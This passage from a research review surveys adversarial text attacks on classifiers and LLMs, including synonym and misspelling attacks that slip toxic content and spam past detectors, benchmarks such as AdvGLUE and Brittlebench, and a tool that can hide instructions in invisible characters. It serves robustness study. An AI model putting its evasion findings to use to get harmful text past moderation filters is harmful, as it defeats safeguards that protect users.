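| TextFooler | 10.4% (78 queries) | 18.2% (360) | 0.1% (682) | 0.87 |
| BERT-ATTACK | 56.8% (139) | 94.6% (401) | 1.4% (2,955) | 0.35 |
| DeepWordBug, stronger setting | 85.4% (22) | 68.8% (75) | 0.0% (182) | 1.03 |
| ROCKET | 72.4% (19) | 97.2% (37) | 6.5% (57) | 1.98 |

BERT-ATTACK had the highest success rate on five of the ten datasets and ROCKET on four. But ROCKET always needed fewer queries than BERT-ATTACK, and its toxic texts almost always stayed toxic, while most of BERT-ATTACK's lost much of their meaning. TextFooler probably did poorly largely because its search relies on confidence scores, which were hidden.

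Contrary to the usual warnings, Chen and colleagues found that no attack on BERT's spam detection succeeded more than 6.5% of the time on either of the two email datasets. BERT's ordinary accuracy on both was above 99%. They tested only this model, so other spam filters might be weaker.

### When a person also has to be fooled

Chen and colleagues concede that spam and fake news work better when they read naturally. Tonni, Faustini and Dras (2025), in *Graded Suspiciousness of Adversarial Texts to Humans*, add the examples of fake reviews and phishing emails, which have to get past a filter and then convince a reader. They collected 3,715 ratings of sentences from film reviews, on a scale from 1 (the rater is very confident that a person wrote the sentence and no computer altered it) to 5 (the rater is very confident that a computer altered it).

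| Text | Average suspicion |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.05 |
| Genetic attack | 2.23 |
| TextFooler | 2.24 |
| Misspellings | 2.55 |
| BAE | 2.68 |

The synonym attacks' sentences were not quite statistically distinguishable from the originals, while the misspelled sentences clearly were. This supports the case for some fluent attacks but not for BAE, whose sentences looked at least as suspicious as the misspelled ones. The ranking isn't settled, because the earlier survey of 378 readers found TextFooler's texts more suspicious than BAE's, and Tonni and colleagues could not explain the difference. The misspelling attack could alter up to half the words in a sentence, far more than a careful scammer would need. A typo that looks odd in a film review may look normal on social media.

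### The spellings people use

A program may misspell a word in a way that a person wouldn't. In *Perturbations in the Wild*, Le, Lee and colleagues (2022) used three attack programs to misspell offensive words, then searched for those misspellings in real comments. On Reddit, they counted a misspelling only if at least 50 people had used it.

| Attack | Found on Reddit | Found in 34 million news comments |
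|---|---|---|
| TextBugger | 51.6% | 7.1% |
| VIPER | 3.2% | 0.13% |
| DeepWordBug | 0% | 0.27% |

The Reddit figures for VIPER and DeepWordBug come from only 31 misspellings each. The test is also strict because it requires an exact match. People do use look-alike characters, but a program choosing among thousands of them will rarely pick the same one a person did. Still, the results weaken the claim that character-level attacks as a class are realistic. Eger and Benz acknowledge that Zéroe's alterations are not always common in large collections of text, but defend them as changes that people can still read.

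Le and colleagues found that people often repeat letters or add hyphens, and often capitalise part of a word to give it a second meaning, as in "democRATs". They extracted more than 600,000 altered spellings from 18 million sentences. An attack using these human-written spellings succeeded about 83% of the time against BERT and 91% against RoBERTa.

Ye and colleagues used the same kind of spellings to build a fixed test for toxicity detectors, altering one important word in each comment. Crowd workers approved 1,339 of 1,707 sentences. Four spelling correctors restored between 58% and 76% of the altered words. The spellings are real, but the researchers chose where to put them, so the sentences do not record actual attempts to avoid moderation.

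A change can lower a model's accuracy and still leave the text easy to read. In *Using Punctuation as an Adversarial Attack on Deep Learning Based NLP Systems*, Formento, Foo and colleagues (2023) found that inserting punctuation into words lowered models' accuracy more than inserting letters did. People also read the punctuated text much faster, though only two people took the reading test.

More recent studies try to imitate particular groups of users. *How Important is 'Perfect' English for Machine Translation Prompts?* (2025) separates the errors of language learners, who make mistakes in spelling and phrasing, from those of casual writers, who combine informal wording with typos. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) points out that most research on typos covers English. It describes a Chinese benchmark, READIN, that includes speech-recognition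 errors and mistakes in typing pinyin, the spelling of Chinese sounds in Latin letters. Software converts pinyin into characters, so a typing mistake can produce a correctly formed but wrong character, an error that random letter edits don't imitate.

Language models have also made fluent attacks easier. Przybyła, McGill and Saggion (2025) used them to rephrase texts in *Attacking Misinformation Detection Using Adversarial Examples Generated by Language Models*, limiting the number of queries to what a real platform might allow. An attacker who can ask a chatbot for a paraphrase no longer needs the dictionaries and embeddings that Eger and Benz had in mind. But Zhu, Bespalov and colleagues (2025) report in *TaeBench* that automatic attacks on toxicity detectors still often yield invalid or ambiguous examples. None of these studies measures how often real evaders misspell words and how often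 they rephrase, which would settle much of the dispute.

### Random errors and deliberate search

Researchers can test the same kind of text change in two ways. An average-case test applies the change at random and measures how often the model makes an error, while a worst-case test searches for a version of the change that causes an error.

Suppose a model errs on a share e of the random variants of a text, and that its errors are independent. The chance of at least one error in n variants is

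1 − (1 − e)ⁿ

If a model has a 5% chance of misreading each variant of a message, and the errors are independent, the chance that it misreads at least one of 20 variants is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. With 59 variants, the chance reaches 95%. A customer who makes a typo usually sends the message once and faces the 5% risk, while someone trying to get past a filter can keep trying until one variant works.

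Errors on variants of the same text are rarely independent. In the extreme case, a model might fail on every variant of 5% of texts and on no variant of the others. Its average error would be 5%, but trying more variants of a text wouldn't help an attacker. A model's average error therefore doesn't determine how well it will do against an attacker who keeps trying.

A guided search can also do much better than random attempts, as TextFooler's word ranking did against BERT on the MR movie-review dataset. Hosseini and colleagues found Perspective "somewhat robust" to random misspellings of toxic words, but the misspellings they selected worked well. One defence they suggest is to block a user temporarily after several rejected attempts, which limits the number of attempts.

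Each kind of benchmark therefore answers a different question:

| Benchmark | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Random changes, such as Zéroe | How often does the model err on text altered in this way? |
| A new search, such as TextFooler | Can an attacker with these rules and this much access find an error? |
| Selected examples, such as AdvGLUE | How many errors does the model share with the models used to choose the examples? |
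| Human spellings, such as NoisyHate | Can the model read the altered words that people write? |
| Security tasks, such as Advbench | Can someone get a harmful text past the model in a few attempts without losing its meaning? |

### Does training on unrealistic attacks help?

Realistic examples can be slow to produce, so a developer might hope to train on unrealistic ones that are faster to generate. In *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks*, Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues (2022) tested whether this protects models against realistic attacks, using text, network traffic and malicious software.

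For text, they classed TextFooler and PWWS as realistic and DeepWordBug's misspellings as unrealistic, which is the reverse of Eger and Benz's view. Their evidence was that LanguageTool filtered out 87.4% of DeepWordBug's successful examples and only 7.3% of TextFooler's. This shows that software can detect the misspellings, but people may still write them. Calling TextFooler realistic is also doubtful, because human judges often found that its sentences had changed in meaning.

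The table gives the accuracy of DistilBERT under attack by TextFooler after each kind of training.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Trained on DeepWordBug | Trained on TextFooler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (MR) | 5.5% | 9.3% | 17.7% |
| Offensive tweets | 11.6% | 19.2% | 43.2% |
| AG News | 16.1% | 17.3% | 26.1% |

Training on misspellings gave some protection against synonym swaps, but much less than training on TextFooler's own examples. The results against PWWS followed the same pattern. Extending the training on misspellings from 5 to 20 passes through the data did not help further. The smaller gains are uncertain because Morris and colleagues found that robustness varies considerably between training runs. Dyrmishi and colleagues did not test whether training on synonyms protects against misspellings, which matters more to a moderator who expects misspelled abuse.

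Training on unrealistic examples helped in one of the other two domains but not in the other. For detecting traffic from botnets (networks of hijacked computers), training on examples that broke the rules of real network traffic raised accuracy under a realistic attack to 100% on all three datasets, from as low as 0%. For detecting malicious software, training on unrealistic examples left accuracy under attack at 75% to 77%, about where it started, while training on altered programs that still worked raised it to 95%.

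Dyrmishi and colleagues explain the differences partly by using cosine similarity to compare the directions in which the two kinds of attack moved each example. The average similarity was 0.39 for malicious software, which fits the lack of protection there. But it was about 0.9 for both text and network traffic, so direction can't explain why protection was partial for text and complete for network traffic. For text, DeepWordBug's examples clustered in a few areas of the model's internal representation while TextFooler's spread much more widely, so training on misspellings missed many weaknesses.

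## Are large language models still weak to these changes?

Large language models handle altered text much better than BERT and RoBERTa did, but they still lose accuracy on it. In a 2026 test of eight models on multiple-choice exams, typing errors aimed at about half the words lowered accuracy by 4 to 9 percentage points. Paraphrasing the question lowered it by about one point or less for seven of the eight models. Much heavier corruption, such as an invisible character after every letter, still makes some models fail but lowers the accuracy of others by only a few points.

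### What changes when the model takes a prompt

A large language model writes its answer as ordinary text, rather than only scoring labels as a fine-tuned classifier does. Its prompt usually combines an instruction with the item to be judged, so a tester can alter the item, the instruction or both. Altering the instruction affects every item in the test.

A program also has to find the answer in the model's reply. *On the Ability of LLMs to Handle Character-Level Perturbations* (Zhuo, Ning and colleagues, 2025) counted a maths answer only if it was a plain integer in a marked box, so "10000" scored a point and "10,000" did not. *aiXamine* (Deniz, Popovic and colleagues, 2025), a platform for testing the safety of language models, flags replies in which the model refuses, goes off topic or admits ignorance, and then applies separate rules for each test. When an alteration lowers a prompted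 model's score, the model may have misread the question, or understood it and answered in the wrong form.

### AdvGLUE and its successors

In 2023, researchers tested ChatGPT on AdvGLUE. DecodingTrust, a study of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from the same year, then added AdvGLUE++, a larger set of GLUE items altered by attacks such as TextFooler, TextBugger and SememePSO. PromptBench, also from 2023, altered the instructions instead of the items.

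AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ are still used to test models. By April 2025, Deniz and colleagues had tested more than 50 models on a collection that includes 576 items from AdvGLUE and 38,054 from AdvGLUE++. They say that GPT-4o, a leading model, is susceptible to adversarial attacks, and they point to items based on MultiNLI in particular. The AdvGLUE items are ordinary classification texts with altered wording, although the overview describes them as jailbreak prompts.

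The 576 AdvGLUE items are probably the small portion that its creators published in 2021, so they may be in the training data of any recent model. A high score on them could reflect memorization instead of robustness.

In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) tested LLaMA-2 and Qwen-2.5 on the sentiment, question-pair and entailment items in AdvGLUE++, measuring how far accuracy fell from the ordinary GLUE items to the altered ones. LLaMA-2 models with 13 billion parameters generally lost more accuracy than those with 7 billion, and the chat versions generally lost more than the base versions. Asante and colleagues suggest that chat models comply with the attack because they are trained to follow instructions. That explanation fits jailbreaks better than it fits a film review with a swapped synonym, which contains no instruction to follow.

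The more capable versions may simply have had more accuracy to lose. If one model falls from 90% to 55% and another from 60% to 45%, the first loses 35 points and the second 15, but the first is still more accurate on the altered text.

### Brittlebench: 15 changes to familiar exams

Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *Brittlebench*, altered the questions in six public multiple-choice benchmarks. These include MMLU, which covers school and university subjects, and GPQA, which has graduate-level science questions. The study first appeared in March 2026, and the figures here come from the October version. It uses 15 changes in four groups:

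- Word-level changes: typos, dropped function words, merged words, split words, spaces around punctuation, and runs of extra spaces.
- Padding: five quotation marks, spaces or line breaks at each end of the question.
- Added context: a persona for the model to adopt, an emotional appeal, or an explanatory rewording.
- Paraphrase: new vocabulary, new sentence structure, or a free rewording, all written by GPT-4o.

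The table gives each model's average accuracy on the original questions and the points it lost under some of the changes. The last two columns show the most damaging change in the group.

| Model | Original questions | Typos | Runs of spaces | Worst padding | Worst paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 78.6% | 4.3 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 74.0% | 9.3 | 4.5 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
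| Qwen3 32B | 81.5% | 7.5 | 1.5 | 5.4 | 0.5 |
| Qwen3 8B | 78.5% | 8.5 | 1.2 | 16.5 | 0.6 |
| Qwen3 4B | 75.7% | 9.3 | 2.5 | 7.2 | 1.2 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.4% | 7.5 | 5.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 64.7% | 7.1 | 5.6 | 10.5 | none |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43.5% | 9.3 | 9.4 | 21.6 | none |

The typo setting gives each word a 50% chance of an error, much like Zéroe's middle level, where keyboard typos lowered RoBERTa's entailment score by 30 points. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but a loss of 4 to 9 points is clearly smaller.

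Runs of spaces lowered Opus 4.5's score the most. Dropping function words lowered it by 4.6 points, merging or splitting words by about 1.9 each, and adding spaces around punctuation by only 0.2. Under the paper's settings, every character has a 10% chance of being followed by up to ten spaces. If the spaces can fall inside words, as this implies, a five-letter word can break in four places and has about a 34% chance (1 − 0.9⁴) of breaking at least once. Elsewhere the paper describes the spaces as falling between words, which should do less harm.

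The abstract's main figure, a loss of about 21%, matches the smallest Llama model's result when five quotation marks are added to each end of the question. Padding lowered the two commercial models' scores by less than two points, and padding with spaces or line breaks slightly raised Opus 4.5's score.

Romanou and colleagues offer two explanations for the small effect of paraphrasing. Models may cope well with rewording, or GPT-4o may have made the questions easier by putting them into more standard language. Paraphrasing raised the scores of both Llama 3.1 models by about 2 to 3 points, which supports the second explanation. Unlike TextFooler's word swaps, neither the paraphrases nor the other 12 changes were chosen because they caused errors, so an attacker who could query these models repeatedly might do more damage.

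GPT-5's results are harder to interpret. With minimal reasoning, it scored lower on the original questions than Qwen3 4B, a far smaller model, so this setting probably understates what GPT-5 can do. Its score also fell by at least 3.5 points under every change except padding. Even adding spaces around punctuation had this effect, though it lowered no other model's score by more than 1.1 points. Such similar drops across changes might come from ordinary variation between runs or from a difference in how the runs were set up. Romanou and colleagues ran each condition once, so the results can't rule this out. Both commercial models date from 2025, and their developers have since released stronger ones.

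The changes seem valid. Three experts and a GPT-5 judge checked whether questions could still be answered, and had the same answer, after the four kinds of change most likely to damage them. The judge found five failures in 2,400 samples. One cause was breaking up a phrase such as "greater than".

### Misread questions or misplaced answers?

Some of the losses in Brittlebench probably come from how the model formats its answers. When the prompt included a few solved examples, Llama 3.1 8B scored 33.1% on the original questions and 10.7% with added quotation marks. Most of the questions have four or five options, so a model that misunderstood them should still score roughly 20% to 25% by guessing. The lower score suggests that many replies contained no answer that the scoring program could extract.

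Opus 4.5's results also suggest that missing answers may account for part of the measured loss. In a separate analysis, Romanou and colleagues excluded every question where their program failed to extract an answer. Without step-by-step reasoning, Opus 4.5 scored 92.0% on the original questions and lost 2.8 points under typos, dropped function words and runs of spaces. In the main results, it scored 78.6% and lost an average of 5.1 points under the same three changes. The separate analysis also seems to give more weight to the larger benchmarks, so missing answers may not explain the whole difference.

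The way a model is tested can affect its score more than changes to the text do. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Qwen3 32B scored 65.1% on unaltered questions in Brittlebench and 95.6% in Zhuo and colleagues' tests. That 30-point gap is larger than most of the losses that Brittlebench measures from altering the questions.

In programming tasks, a model can understand the request and still fail because it copies the altered words into its code. Word-level changes lowered Qwen3 32B's score on HumanEval, a set of short coding problems, from 37.2% to 0.9%, and Llama 3.3 70B's from 47.6% to 1.8%. The models wrote lines such as "return numbe r - i nt(numbe r)", where the logic is right but the broken words prevent the program from running.

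### Rankings and averages

Romanou and colleagues report that a single change altered the ranking of the six open-weight models in 63% of cases. This sounds dramatic, but a swap between two neighbours is enough to count. They measured agreement between rankings with Spearman's correlation,

ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where n is the number of models and d is how many places each one moves. If two neighbours among six models swap places, Σd² is 2 and ρ is 1 − 12/210, or 0.94. With no solved examples in the prompt, the average was 0.91 for spaces around punctuation, 0.82 for typos and 0.63 for added line breaks. Typos therefore usually left the order roughly intact, while line breaks often changed it substantially.

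Brittlebench also has a "brittleness score", which is the share of the variation in a model's right and wrong answers that comes from the version of the question. If Y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, its variance splits into two parts:

Var(Y) = variance between questions + average variance within a question

The brittleness score is the variance from wording divided by the total variance. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models and more than a quarter for the commercial ones. The score can be high even when few answers are unstable. Suppose a model gets 99 of 100 questions right in every version and the last one right in half its versions. The total variance is 0.995 × 0.005, or about 0.005, and the variance from wording is 0.25 / 100, or 0.0025, so the brittleness score is about 50%.

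Average accuracy can also hide instability. In *perturber*, Tran (2026) swapped commonly confused words, such as "their" and "there", in ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. In early results, about fifty of each model's answers changed, but its accuracy barely did because the newly wrong and newly right answers nearly cancelled out.

### perturber: one definition for each change

The amount of text changed by "typos" can vary widely between studies. Brittlebench's typos affect about half the words in a question. *Reliability Scaling Laws for Quantized Large Language Models* (Ayadi, Daróczi and colleagues, 2026) illustrates its mildest level with a single wrong letter, as in "What is the capital of Frence?" *How Perturbations Propagate* (Chan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets an error rate per character. At a rate of 5%, a five-letter word has a 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%, chance of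 containing an error.

Tran, at IBM, argues that results from different studies aren't comparable because each team writes its own version of the same change. perturber, released in October 2026, is a program meant to give them a shared one. It defines 68 changes in 11 families:

| Family | Example |
|---|---|
| Control | Leave the text unchanged |
| Word level | Drop the apostrophe from "don't" |
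| Character | Replace a Latin "a" with the Cyrillic letter that looks the same |
| Formatting | Break lines at a fixed width |
| Schema | Reorder the fields in a description of structured data |
| Normalisation | Change straight quotation marks to curly ones |
| Padding | Add line breaks at each end |
| Context | Begin with an emotional appeal |
| Paraphrase | Translate into another language and back |
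| Reasoning | Change the order of the premises |
| Adversarial | Hide an instruction in invisible characters |

Each request applies one change, and a researcher combines changes by making successive requests. The order can affect the result, so capitalising "hello world" and then merging the words gives "HelloWorld", but merging first does not. The same text, settings and random seed always produce the same output, except when a language model does the rewriting. Tran marks eight changes, including the hidden instructions, as outside the scope of a robustness test because they add content or change the task.

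The program doesn't measure any model's robustness, and it has little evidence that its changes preserve meaning. Tran applied the changes to six short inputs and had Llama 3.3 70B compare each result with the original. The model accepted every formatting, normalisation and padding change, 74% of the word-level ones, and 67% of all the changes within scope. It also accepted at least one doubtful rewrite, in which "What is the capital of France" became a question beginning "Why did the capital of France". Brittlebench's 99.8% comes from a looser test, which checks only whether the correct answer is still the same.

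A shared definition ensures only that two teams alter the text in the same way. For their results to be comparable, they also need the same prompt and the same rules for extracting answers, as the GSM8K scores show.

### How models read broken words

Large language models still use subword tokenisers, so a misspelling breaks a word into unfamiliar pieces. Zhuo and colleagues studied an extreme case, inserting one, two or three invisible characters, chosen at random from a set of 256, after every character of a maths or programming problem. With one insertion, "the" becomes six characters, three of them invisible. They wanted to discourage cheating in online exams, because a student would see a normal question but a chatbot would receive a corrupted copy.

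The table shows accuracy on GSM8K by the number of invisible characters inserted after each visible one. "Thinking" means the model writes out its reasoning before answering.

| Model | None | One | Two | Three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 94.4% | 88.5% | 80.0% | 70.6% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 96.3% | 82.2% | 61.0% | 32.8% |
| Qwen3 235B, thinking | 96.4% | 79.8% | 52.2% | 36.6% |
| Qwen3 235B | 94.8% | 66.3% | 34.3% | 19.9% |
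| Qwen3 30B, thinking | 95.6% | 57.5% | 7.0% | 2.2% |
| Qwen3 30B | 94.1% | 43.4% | 4.7% | 2.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 10.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |

The insertions both split words into single characters and add noise. To separate these effects, Zhuo and colleagues gave the models clean problems but made the tokeniser treat every character as a separate token.

| Model | Normal pieces | One piece per character |
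|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 95.6% | 93.0% |
| Qwen3 4B | 90.9% | 86.4% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 85.3% | 58.6% |
| Qwen3 0.6B | 58.9% | 24.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 93.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 82.8% | 69.6% |

Splitting text into single characters does little harm by itself to the larger models. Llama 3.1 70B scored 88.3% on problems spelled out character by character but only 10.0% when an invisible character followed each one, so the invisible characters caused most of the drop.

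Merging letters into the wrong tokens can harm accuracy more than splitting words into small ones. When Zhuo and colleagues inserted a visible letter A after every character, Qwen3 30B's accuracy fell to 3.2%, lower than with two As after each character. The tokeniser had often merged a single A with a neighbouring letter, producing a token that mixed the word with the noise. Forcing each character into its own token removed this anomaly. Ordinary misspellings can cause similar merges, which may be one reason they do more harm than simple splitting.

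The models repair some of the altered text in their replies. Without thinking mode and with one insertion, Qwen3 30B wrote a correct copy of the original problem in 22% of its replies, and 93% of those replies reached the right answer. It wrote a faulty copy in 45% of replies and answered 28% of those correctly, slightly less than the 33% it got right when it wrote no copy. Attempting a repair therefore doesn't help unless the repair is correct, and the problems the model repairs correctly may be the easiest ones.

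Unlike BERT, a prompted model can be warned about the noise, so Zhuo and colleagues could test whether repair causes the improvement. Telling Qwen3 30B to remove the meaningless characters before doing the task raised its accuracy from 43.4% to 66.0%, and giving it one worked example instead raised it to 78.8%. The example raised Llama 3.1 70B from 10.0% to 50.8%. Much of the apparent weakness therefore came from the models not using an ability they already had. With three insertions, however, Qwen3 30B reached only 8.5% even with the worked example.

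Zhuo and colleagues think the model recovers the meaning of altered text gradually as the text passes through its layers. They found that some attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text, focus mainly on the visible characters. This fits their explanation but doesn't prove it, because they didn't test the effect of disabling those heads. The models don't seem to apply a fixed rule such as "skip every second character", since they wrote their clean copies in whole words or word pieces, not letter by letter. A fixed rule should also work equally well on long and short texts, but adding irrelevant background to the start of the altered problem lowered Qwen3 30B's accuracy from 43.4% to as low as 5.2%. On clean text, the same background lowered it by less than one point.

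### Tracing the damage inside a model

Chan and colleagues tried to trace the damage through the network, using four versions of GPT-2 and two small Qwen2.5 models. These models are much weaker than current systems, so the results may not apply to those systems. They altered 300 Wikipedia passages in six ways and compared the text each model generated from the clean and altered versions. Their "output divergence" is the number of edits needed to turn one output into the other, divided by the length of the longer one.

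At a 5% rate, keyboard typos produced a divergence of 0.51 in the smallest GPT-2, compared with 0.13 for synonyms. Typos also did more damage in Brittlebench, but part of the gap in the GPT-2 results arises because the rate applies to characters for typos and to words for synonyms, so typos affect far more words.

Typos and random character changes also moved GPT-2's internal representations furthest from those of the clean text. Some of this movement is an artefact of matching tokens by position. A misspelling usually adds tokens, so the 50th token of the altered text may belong to a different word from the 50th token of the clean text.

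To find the components that matter, Chan and colleagues used activation patching. They ran the model on the altered text but replaced one attention head's output with its output on the clean text, then measured how much of the damage this undid:

recovery = (patched result − altered result) / (clean result − altered result)

A recovery of 1 would mean that one head's clean output had restored normal behaviour. Heads that tend to copy a word from the input towards the output gave the most recovery. When random word pieces were substituted into the text, a head's copying score correlated with its recovery at about 0.74. But the method needs the clean and altered texts to have the same number of pieces, so Chan and colleagues could use it only for substituted and shuffled pieces. It can't show how a model repairs a misspelling.

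Their other experiment compared random substitutions with ones chosen by a version of HotFlip, at the same positions. At a 5% substitution rate, the chosen substitutions gave a divergence of 0.24 to 0.26 across the six models, compared with 0.18 for random ones. Like BERT, all six models were therefore more vulnerable to chosen substitutions than to random ones, though the difference is modest by this measure.

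To find which layers of LLaMA-2 were most affected, Asante and colleagues used gradients to estimate each layer's influence on the model's loss, then compared the estimates for clean GLUE items and their AdvGLUE++ versions. The estimates changed most for the embedding layer, which turns word pieces into numbers. An altered word first enters the network there, so the result doesn't show whether later layers reduce the effect or amplify it.

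### Do size, reasoning and compression change robustness?

Larger models handle heavy corruption much better. With one invisible character after each visible one, Qwen3 235B scored 66.3% and Qwen3 30B 43.4%, although they were nearly equal on clean problems. Size helps less with typos, which in Brittlebench lowered Qwen3's score by 9.3 points at 4 billion parameters and 7.5 points at 32 billion. Model family can matter more than size. Qwen3 4B kept 86.4% accuracy on problems split into single characters, while the larger Llama 3.1 8B kept only 69.6%.

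Reasoning also seems to help more under heavy noise than under word-level changes. Asking Opus 4.5 to reason step by step reduced its average loss under three word-level changes from 2.79 points to 2.38. A GPT-5 judge rated the reasoning about two points out of 100 lower when the question was corrupted. Under the heaviest noise, DeepSeek-Reasoner scored 70.6%, compared with 32.8% for DeepSeek-Chat. Writing before answering gives a model room to reconstruct a badly damaged question, but a question with ordinary typos may need little reconstruction.

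Quantisation stores a model's parameters in fewer bits to save memory. Ayadi and colleagues applied 15 everyday changes, including typos, slang and emoji, to TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. They state in their abstract that quantisation makes models more robust, but Llama 3 8B's accuracy on the altered questions stayed about the same when its parameters went from 16 bits to 4. With some methods, though, the model's uncertainty became a better guide to which of its answers were wrong.

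Quantisation can raise accuracy indirectly by making room for a larger model. Qwen3 32B at 4 bits takes up the same 15.3 gigabytes as Qwen3 8B at 16 bits. Ayadi and colleagues found that, for a given amount of memory, 4-bit models were the most accurate on altered questions, while compression to 2 bits usually did too much damage to be worthwhile.

Asante and colleagues report that LLaMA-2 13B often lost less accuracy on AdvGLUE++ after another kind of compression, which replaces large tables of parameters with smaller ones. A compressed model that does worse on ordinary text has less accuracy to lose, so a smaller drop doesn't show that it gets more of the altered items right.
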